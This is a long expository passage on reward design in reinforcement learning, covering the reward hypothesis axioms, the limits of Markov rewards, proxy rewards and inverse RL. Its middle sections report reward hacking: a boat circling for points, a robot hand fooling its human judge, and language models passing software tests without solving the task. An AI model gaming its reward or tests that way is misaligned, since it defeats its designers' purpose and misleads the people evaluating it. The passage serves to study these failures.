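These four axioms are already enough for a weak version of the reward hypothesis. The designer can reward each step with the change in utility it brings, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and computing it could require a complete memory. It is harder to say when a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, is enough.

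### The fifth axiom

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. Write t·A for a step t followed by A, where A is a history or a gamble. The axiom requires that putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. Expressed purely as a preference, it is

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B  ~  1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A

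where the fractions are probabilities and ~ means that the person is indifferent between the two gambles.

Suppose t is a ten-minute wait in the rain, A is a concert and B is a lecture. If γ(t) is 1, each side of the formula is a fair coin toss. On the left, the person either waits and then hears the concert, or goes straight into the lecture. On the right, the concert and the lecture are swapped. The axiom requires even someone who strongly prefers the concert to be indifferent, because both gambles give the same chance of waiting and the same chance of each event. If γ(t) is 0.5, the wait also halves the value of whatever follows it, and the two gambles are equally good when each gives the wait a probability of two thirds.

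Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier used a simpler condition, *memorylessness*, which requires that the past never changes which future a person prefers. It gives the same result, except that the factor γ(t) can be larger than 1.

### From preferences to a reward

Bowling and colleagues' main result is the *Markov Reward Theorem*. A person's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward function r and a discount function γ such that expected utility ranks every gamble as the person does, and

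u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. The empty history has a utility of 0. Unlike the usual discount factor, γ(t) can vary from step to step. A step that ends a game can have a γ of 0, for example, so that nothing after it counts.

The equation above follows from the axioms if r(t) is defined as the utility of the step t on its own. We derive it by replacing A with h and B with the empty history in the fifth axiom, taking the utility of both sides, and multiplying by 1 + γ(t).

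We can use the equation to recover a reward. Suppose u(t) = 1, u(h) = 4 and u(t·h) = 3. Then r(t) = 1, and since 3 = 1 + 4γ(t), γ(t) = 0.5. If we set u(h) at 4, we can infer the other two utilities from the person's indifference between t and a 25% chance of h, and between t·h and a 75% chance of h, with nothing happening otherwise. Setting u(h) at 8 instead would double the reward to 2 but leave γ(t) at 0.5, because only the reward has an arbitrary scale.

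The fifth axiom is demanding. With the same numbers, putting t in front of another history with a utility of 8 must give a utility of 1 + (0.5 × 8) = 5. If the person's choices imply 6 instead, γ(t) would have to be 0.625 for this history and 0.5 for the earlier one, so no Markov reward can represent the person's preferences.

Bowling and colleagues have also published the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check confirms that the theorem follows from the axioms, but it doesn't establish whether real goals satisfy them.

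### Two tasks that defeat a Markov reward

A year before that theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for tasks that no Markov reward could express. They imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. In the simplest version, the task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same return and every other policy earns less.

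One of their counterexamples, the *steady-state* case, involves a state that the agent never reaches. For example, a robot might work in a kitchen and be unable to get into the garage. Alice accepts only the policy of wiping the counters in the kitchen and sweeping the floor in the garage. Another policy also wipes the counters but would do nothing in the garage. Since the robot never enters the garage, both policies produce the same behaviour and earn the same return under any reward. The example violates Bowling and colleagues' assumption that a preference between two policies depends only on the histories they produce, but it violates none of the five axioms.

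How a robot would act in a place it can't reach can matter, because the place may be out of reach only during training. In CoinRun, for example, the agent encountered levels with the coin somewhere else only after training.

The other counterexample, the *entailment* case, is more troubling because the agent visits every state. In a simplified version, a robot works on Saturday and Sunday, and each day it either cooks or cleans. Alice wants it to cook one day and clean the other, in either order. Saturday's action doesn't affect Sunday's situation, and the reward depends only on the day and the action. Suppose Alice tries rewards of 3 for cooking and 2 for cleaning on Saturday, and 1 for cooking and 4 for cleaning on Sunday.

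| Saturday | Sunday | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Clean | 3 + 4 = 7 | Yes |
| Clean | Cook | 2 + 1 = 3 | Yes |
| Cook | Cook | 3 + 1 = 4 | No |
| Clean | Clean | 2 + 4 = 6 | No |

The acceptable policies have a combined return of 10, and so do the unacceptable ones. The two totals are equal whatever rewards Alice chooses, because each pair of policies uses each of the four rewards exactly once. No choice of rewards can therefore give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones, since that would make their combined return higher too. Discounting Sunday's rewards makes no difference, because it shrinks them equally in both pairs.

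This task breaks the fifth axiom. If the robot cooked on Saturday, Alice prefers that it clean on Sunday, and if it cleaned on Saturday, she prefers that it cook. The axiom allows an earlier step to weaken a preference between two futures but not to reverse it.

Some of the failures come from requiring all acceptable policies to earn the same return. Suppose Alice accepts everything except cleaning on both days. If the three acceptable policies earn the same return, cleaning twice must earn it too, because each return is the sum of the two days' rewards. If their returns may differ, she can give cleaning a lower reward than cooking on each day, so that cleaning twice earns the lowest return. But no reward can express the original task, one of each, even if the acceptable policies' returns may differ.

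To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that expressed them. The share that did have such a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact proportions may not carry over to larger environments.

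Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. However, Alice has to know which environment the agent will work in. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward being suitable in both.

### Giving the reward a memory

The usual reply to the entailment case is to enlarge the state. If the robot's state on Sunday includes what it did on Saturday, Alice can give a reward of 1 for doing the other job and 0 for repeating the first. The reward is still Markov because it depends only on the latest state and action. Bowling and colleagues allow for this in a version of their theorem where the designer observes more than the agent does and the reward is based on the designer's observations.

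One remembered fact is enough here, but a reward that might depend on the entire past is much harder to learn, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With a choice between cooking and cleaning each day, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 days. Abel and colleagues gave this difficulty as one reason for concentrating on Markov rewards. A designer who enlarges the state therefore has to know which facts about the past matter.

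A larger state helps with goals that break only the fifth axiom. If a goal breaks one of the other four, its preferences have no utility function of the required kind, so adding memory to the state cannot produce a reward that represents all of them.

### Constraints and risk

Many real goals have the form "do as well as possible at this, provided that doesn't get too bad". Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal can break independence. In their example, an agent chooses L or R twice, and each of the four histories has a total for a main reward and for a second reward:

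| History | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected main reward while keeping the expected second reward at 0 or above. A fair coin toss between RL and RR has an expected main reward of 0.5 and an expected second reward of 0, so it meets the constraint. LL has a higher main reward, but its second reward of −1 breaks the constraint. The designer therefore prefers the coin toss to LL.

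Mixing each option half-and-half with RR turns the coin toss into a gamble with an expected main reward of 0.25, and LL into one with an expected main reward of 0.5 and an expected second reward of exactly 0. Both mixtures are allowed, so the designer now prefers the one containing LL. This reversal violates independence. It happens because the constraint applies to the average second reward, and mixing in RR brings LL's average within the limit.

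A designer could try replacing the constraint with a penalty by multiplying the second reward by a weight and adding it to the main one. If the weight is below 0.5, LL scores higher than RR, and an agent that always chooses LL breaks the constraint. If the weight is above 0.5, RR scores highest, and the agent earns no main reward. At exactly 0.5, LL and RR tie, so the agent has no reason to prefer the even mixture of the two that the designer wants.

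Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained goals do not always fit their definition of a goal. The theorem therefore still holds, but the objection is largely right, because a limit on average emissions or average waiting time is an ordinary thing to want.

Aversion to risk can break more than one axiom. Suppose a fair coin gives an agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. The designer scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always taking 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of 0.75. Taking the opposite of what the coin gave always gives a total of 1, so the variance is 0 and the score is 1. This second policy is better, but it requires the agent to remember the coin's result. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example, attribute the failure to the fifth axiom, and repair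 it by enlarging the state.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) instead says that risk-sensitive goals conflict with the independence axiom. It points to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people give extra weight to certainty in a way the axiom rules out.

Both diagnoses are right. The designer in the coin example prefers a certain total of 1, which scores 1, to an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.75. If each option is mixed half-and-half with a total of 10, the second has a higher average (5.75 against 5.5) and a lower variance (about 18.2 against 20.3), so the designer now prefers it. This reversal violates independence. Adding the coin's result to the state lets a reward pick out the best policy in the original game, but no reward can match all of this designer's preferences between gambles.

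Some kinds of caution avoid this problem. Someone who prefers £50 for certain to an even chance of £100 or nothing can satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. For example, if their utility is the square root of the money they end up with, the £50 gives them about 7.1 and the gamble gives them 5 on average. If the money arrives in several payments, the state has to include the running total, because an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has a lot.

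### Several objectives, and values that resist comparison

*Scalar reward is not enough*, by Peter Vamplew and co-authors, replies to the 2021 hypothesis, but its objection also applies to Sutton's. Silver and his co-authors suggested that a single reward could combine several objectives by weighting them. Vamplew's group point out that no weighting will select certain trade-offs.

Suppose one delivery robot scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and a third scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced robot always has a weighted score of 4, and at least one of the others always scores 5 or more. No choice of weights therefore ranks the balanced robot first, even if it is the only one anyone would want to use.

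This is a problem for weighted sums, but not necessarily for all single-number rewards. At the end of the day, a designer could give a reward equal to the lower of the robot's two total scores. The balanced robot would then win with 4. The state would have to include both running totals. Vamplew's group also argue that animals have no fixed rate of exchange between food and water, because the value of each depends on hunger and thirst. A single reward can allow for that too if the state includes the animal's hunger and thirst.

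Strict priorities are harder to express as a reward. Suppose a designer puts safety first and uses speed only to choose between equally safe options. Continuity requires some probability of injury at which a gamble between a fast, safe trip and a trip with an injury is exactly as good as a slow, safe trip. This designer rejects the gamble if there is any chance of injury and prefers it if there is none, so no probability makes the two equal.

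In practice, a large enough penalty may be a good substitute for a strict priority. If speed is never worth more than 10 points per trip, and any two policies with different risks differ by at least one injury per million trips, a penalty of more than 10 million points per injury will always make the safer policy score higher. But the designer needs to know both figures. Probably few people hold strict priorities anyway, since someone who put safety before everything else would never cross a road to buy milk.

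*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* raises a deeper objection to completeness, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. Happiness and justice may have no common scale, and the same may be true of ordinary experiences such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Having no preference in such a case is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between the walk and the breakfast would choose the breakfast if it came with a free coffee. If they still cannot choose, they did not value the two options equally.

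A defender of the axiom can reply that an agent must act, and that any action it takes treats one option as at least as good as the other. But this shows only that the agent needs a way of choosing, and a person might be content for it to choose arbitrarily. A reward gives every option a number, so it settles every comparison, including those the designer never considered or would have refused to make. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan therefore advise researchers to keep using rewards but to recognise what they give up by doing so.

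People's actual choices also break the axioms, for instance when someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a coherent goal without always pursuing it coherently.

### What a reward of 7 means

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence. Two sentences can differ in form but have the same meaning. In Abel and Ho's account, the numbers in a reward function are its form, and its meaning is the ranking of policies that results from adding them up. A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself. If a designer doubles every reward, the 7 becomes 14, but the ranking stays the same.

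Some seemingly harmless changes to a reward alter the goal it expresses. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours adds an intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. If each improvement earns a bonus and a slower day carries no penalty, the best strategy is to alternate slow and fast days for ever. To prevent this, the runner must also lose points for getting slower. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved more generally that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they take a form in which gains and losses cancel when the agent returns to where it started.

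A designer could specify a goal in a notation other than a reward. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 notations by the tasks they can express. They include logical formulas about the order of events and *reward machines*, which add a small memory to an ordinary reward. Several of these notations can each express a task that the others cannot. The highest-ranked notations can express every task that those below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise them in general. Markov rewards remain popular largely because an algorithm can calculate the value of a step from the value of the next one, which makes them easy to work with.

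Subramani and colleagues also note that many methods for learning a reward from human data assume a Markov reward. The 2017 experiments by Christiano and his co-authors used such a method. These methods cannot represent a goal that depends on past events the state does not record, however much data they have. The problem is smaller when a language model receives one score for a complete response, because the score can depend on the whole text. Completeness and independence matter just as much in that case.

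### A reward that exists but that nobody can write

The Markov Reward Theorem derives the reward from a person's preferences, and Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm for doing so. For every possible step, the algorithm requires the person's ranking of taking that step once and taking it twice in a row, and the odds at which the person would exchange each for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If a step t has utility u(t) = 1 and taking it twice has utility 1.5, the algorithm calculates γ(t) = 1.5/1 − 1 = 0.5, as before.

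The amount of work grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps, but that number can be enormous. A black-and-white camera with 10 by 10 pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different images, or about 10³⁰. No one could rank them all, and few people could write a rule that gave each one the right number. Vamplew's group similarly point out that describing the squirrel's behaviour as maximising a reward for survival does not tell an engineer how to build a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

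The theorem therefore proves that a suitable reward exists for any goal that satisfies the axioms, but not that anyone can write it down.

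## Why a written reward departs from what its designer wants

Designers who cannot write down the exact reward write a simpler one and hope that it leads to the same behaviour. Researchers call the reward that the agent optimises the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* would score behaviour exactly as the designer does. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that terms like "reward hacking" unfairly blame the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward. Reward hacking results from a fault in the reward, unlike the CoinRun failure, in which the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

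A written reward can fail because the designer leaves something out. A kitchen robot that earns a point for each clean plate and loses nothing for a broken one has no incentive to avoid breaking plates. A robot may also be able to tamper with the measurement, for instance by covering the camera that reports dirty counters. Or the reward may work only under the conditions in which the designer tested it, such as a simulated kitchen where plates never slip. These causes can overlap, but they call for different repairs: adding a term to the reward, protecting the sensor, or testing in more realistic conditions.

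### A boat race and two robots

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of omission, which comes from the video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing a boat race quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing.

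The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent scored 20% more than human players on average.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full course has 40 targets worth 10 points each and takes 100 seconds, after which the race ends. Finishing then earns 400 points. If a lap of the lagoon takes 6 seconds and earns 30 points, circling for 100 seconds earns about 500. A 150-point bonus for finishing would make completing the course the better strategy, but only if the game stopped after 100 seconds. If the agent could circle for 300 seconds, it would earn about 1,500 points, and the bonus would have to exceed about 1,100. The designer would have to know about the lagoon to choose the right bonus.

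The DeepMind article *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws on a collection of about 60 such cases. It classes the boat's targets as *reward shaping*, meaning extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal. The boat's reward breaks Ng's condition for safe shaping, because each lap returns the boat to the same place with 30 more points.

A simulated robot hand from DeepMind's collection failed because its position could mislead the person judging it. The hand was supposed to grasp an object while the person watched its attempts on video. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. This example comes from the 2017 experiments by Christiano and his co-authors, which used a learned reward, so learning the reward did not remove the problem.

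A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption that the designer may never have noticed making. The designer of a real traffic system could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that the software controlling the roads has no security holes.

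### Rewards for self-driving cars

Famous failures do not show how often people write bad rewards. Knox and colleagues looked more systematically for flawed rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in depth and usually had to correspond with the authors, because only one of the ten fully described its task.

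In 13 of the 19, the reward included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Staying centred and keeping to one lane often accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten had shaped rewards, and none of these came with a guarantee that the shaping left the best policy unchanged.

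Knox and colleagues then compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the car to stay parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the trip with the crash a higher return.

A further test used the continuity axiom to find how much crash risk is acceptable under each reward. Suppose a successful trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0 and a crash halfway earns −400. Driving and staying parked are equally good when 80% of trips succeed, because (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 400) = 0. If a full trip is 10 km, the four successful trips and one half trip per crash add up to 45 km, so driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car covers more than 45 km per collision.

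Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, so real-world standards do not apply to it. The calculations also ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used during training, so they do not predict exactly how the trained cars would drive.

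One reason to make the penalty for crashing small is that, with a large one, a car that still drives badly may learn that it gets more reward by not driving, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car gets better. Either approach would let the final reward reflect the risk people accept.

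Even a single reward term can be hard to write. Knox and colleagues would rather commute in a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest than in one that always stops halfway, but a reward for the fraction of the route completed gives both the same average.

### Rewards by trial and error

Knox and colleagues learned how designers had arrived at eight of the rewards. In all eight cases, the designers had chosen some terms and weights, trained an agent, and adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate survey of 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way.

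Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for a small game called Hungry-Thirsty. Each person had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings. The participants came from four American research universities, and more than half were doctoral students. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth.

The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The true reward is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Although this was the obvious choice and every algorithm on offer could learn from it,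 97% of the participants added shaping, which adjusts the reward to guide learning.

The submitted rewards led to the correct optimal policy in 83% of cases when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants had written a reward that did not work for the task in general.

One participant chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
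|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking looks sensible and puts being neither hungry nor thirsty first. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent can eat for ten steps before it becomes thirsty. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 on the walk to the food, 10 × 1 while eating, and 9 × −1 on the walk back, when it is hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. An agent that stays by the water and never gets thirsty earns 0.3 per step.

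Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose rewards by judging how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for a simple environment that even a small reward for a means, such as drinking, can make an agent abandon the end. If an agent gets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal but can reach it only once every 50 steps, it averages 2 per step. A mistaken reward of 5 per step for staying at an intermediate stage is enough to keep it there.

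Trial and error also fitted rewards to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. They tested all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward did much better than the one they submitted with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

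Changing the discount factor had a similar effect. The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed the real task, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A reward's success in one experiment was therefore a poor predictor of its success in another.

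The study tested one small game with participants who had only an hour, so its percentages may not apply to professional engineers with more time. But the game was much simpler than driving, and anyone could write its true reward as four numbers.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could write a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but still safe to optimise. They call two rewards *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

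J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, moving from one policy to the other improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as cleaning each room is all-or-nothing. It sometimes scores a better policy the same as a worse one, but never lower.

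The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives no reward for the kitchen, so it scores the policies 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher because it is slightly more likely to clean the attic.

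Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with all the policies that differ slightly from it. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must be *equivalent*, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order. The only exception is when one of the rewards is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

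Expected return is a sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, weighted by the rewards. If two non-trivial rewards rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or that rarely act at random, does not prevent this, because those sets also contain open sets of policies, where such changes are possible.

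Finite sets of policies are different. The original version of Skalse and colleagues' second theorem required only two policies that behave differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this is not enough. With just two policies, a reward can only rank them in the same order as the true reward, reverse that order or make them equal, so it must be equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively.

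The corrected theorem concerns a policy's *visit counts*, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each situation. If the visit counts of a finite set of policies do not all lie on one line, every reward has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable but not equivalent. The proxy for the attic and bedroom is an example. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the correction as minor, since the visit counts of real sets of policies rarely lie on a line.

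The definition is very strict. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. They cite experiments in which researchers built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

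*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding definition of reward hacking, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also discusses. The definition assumes a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. This is closer to a designer's worry that training will make things worse.

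### The cost of leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show when leaving something out of a reward is certain to do harm. In their model, people care about several features of the world, but the proxy reward includes only some of them. All the features draw on shared resources, so past a certain point the agent can increase one only by reducing another.

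The paper's main example is a system that recommends content. A simple version has two features, advertising revenue a and community well-being b. People value the sum a + b, and their limited attention imposes the constraint a² + b² ≤ 100, with neither feature below 0. The proxy rewards only revenue.

| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| 5 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
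| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At the start, raising revenue from 2 to 3 lowers well-being by about 0.3 units, so optimising the proxy helps. Raising it from 9 to 10 removes the remaining 4.36 units. The proxy keeps rising, but people end up worse off than when they started, and an early check of the results would have shown only improvement.

The loss is limited here because well-being cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility can fall below any chosen level if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Their theorem also requires that a large enough change in any direction be either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if the features contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each unit of a feature uses at least some minimum amount of the resource, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks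 towards zero as a feature grows.

The theorem applies only where the omitted features compete with the rewarded ones. A chess program, for example, can win more games without using up anything else its designer cares about, apart from some computing time. The theorem also assumes the agent keeps optimising the same proxy for as long as it can.

One possible remedy is to change that last assumption. In the example, a person could switch the proxy from revenue to well-being once revenue passed 7.07. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy can guarantee improvement if the agent does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Another remedy is to keep the omitted features constant, but this is difficult when nobody has a complete list of them.

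### The case for written rewards

A written reward can often be repaired because people can read it. In another of DeepMind's examples, a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot instead flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face. Anyone who reads the rule can see what is missing, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the red block to be the right way up and aligned with the top of the blue one.

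A written reward can also be audited. Knox and colleagues could calculate how the reward for a crash compares with the reward for staying parked, without training anything. They note that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward for driving without already knowing the right one, although their tests can provide a partial check. Writing the reward also lets people see its trade-offs. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, using figures such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life, which many people would dispute.

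Where success is easy to measure, as in board games, a written reward may be the best choice. AlphaGo's reward for winning at Go led it to "Move 37", which surprised human experts. OpenAI says of using imperfect proxies that "often this works well". In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write that most known reward hacking has been harmless and fixable, but they expect the danger to grow as agents become more capable.

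Reading a reward rule does not reveal everything it rewards. The CoastRunners scoring system was simple, but its effect surprised the researchers. Even a direct measure of success may have gaps. For example, some language models rewarded for passing software tests have learned to pass them without solving the problem.

These failures justify looking for other sources of information about the goal, but they do not show that a learned reward will be better. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to learned rewards too, and they conclude that such rewards are almost certainly hackable. A designer can also combine sources. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) has the designer list the outcomes that matter, then uses people's preferences to narrow the weights. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind.

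People's behaviour can provide information that a written reward leaves out. OpenAI suggested training the CoastRunners agent on human demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course.

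## Inferring a reward from behaviour

A program can learn from a recording of someone playing CoastRunners in two ways. *Behavioural cloning* trains it to imitate the player, using the screen at each moment as the input and the player's move as the correct output. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the moves. In the university lecture *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown summarises the difference as cloning answering "How?" and IRL answering "Why?".

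Cloning needs much less computation than IRL, but its errors compound. If a cloned agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and any mistake takes it somewhere the player never went, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. An agent that has learned the right reward can work out how to get back on course. McGill University's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences* recommend cloning when the policy is simple and IRL when the reward is simpler than the policy. For example, the reward "finish the race quickly" is much shorter than a list of what to do at every bend.

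### Which rewards fit a policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began by working out every reward that makes an observed policy optimal. In the simplest version of the problem, the program is given the whole policy and a model of how each action changes the state, and the reward depends only on the state.

Suppose a cat can move freely between a kitchen and a hall, and always chooses to be in the kitchen at the next step. Let k and h be its rewards for each step spent in the kitchen and the hall, and let the discount factor γ be 0.5. Starting in the kitchen, the cat earns k + 0.5k + 0.25k + …, which adds up to 2k. Starting in the hall, it earns h and then half of 2k, or h + k. Its policy is optimal only if starting in the kitchen is worth at least as much as starting in the hall, so 2k ≥ h + k, which simplifies to k ≥ h.

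The general condition makes the same comparison for any number of states:

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every alternative action a

Here R lists the reward for each state. P* contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and Pₐ contains those probabilities if the agent takes action a instead. I is the identity matrix. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) derives the condition in two steps. First, the value of each state is its reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by γ. This gives V = R + γP*V, so V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R. Second, the observed action must lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

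Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, always satisfies the condition, because every state then has the same value and no action is better than any other. The cat's behaviour fits rewards of 1 and 0, 100 and −3, or 7 and 7. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a slightly more complex example with two features, where the policy shows only that neither feature has a positive weight and that one weight is at least 2.539 times as large in magnitude as the other.

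Ng and Russell chose among the solutions by preferring rewards under which the observed action beats the next best one by a wide margin. They also limited the size of the rewards and subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of their absolute values, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. For the cat, the margin is k − h in each room, so the program maximises

2(k − h) − λ(|k| + |h|)

If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, any λ below 2 gives k = 1 and h = −1. Any λ above 2 makes both zero, so too strong a preference for simplicity produces the useless answer again.

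On a grid of 16 by 16 squares, Zhu and colleagues used this method to recover a reward whose best policy matched the original in 94% of squares. They also found that searching for one reward to explain all of an expert's behaviour is likely to return zero if the expert switches between conflicting goals, as a cat does when it visits its bowl and then the window. Their remedy is to divide the recording into stretches and infer a reward for each.

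### Matching what the expert achieves

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that an agent can perform as well as an expert without finding the expert's true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as plates cleaned and plates broken. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature under that policy.

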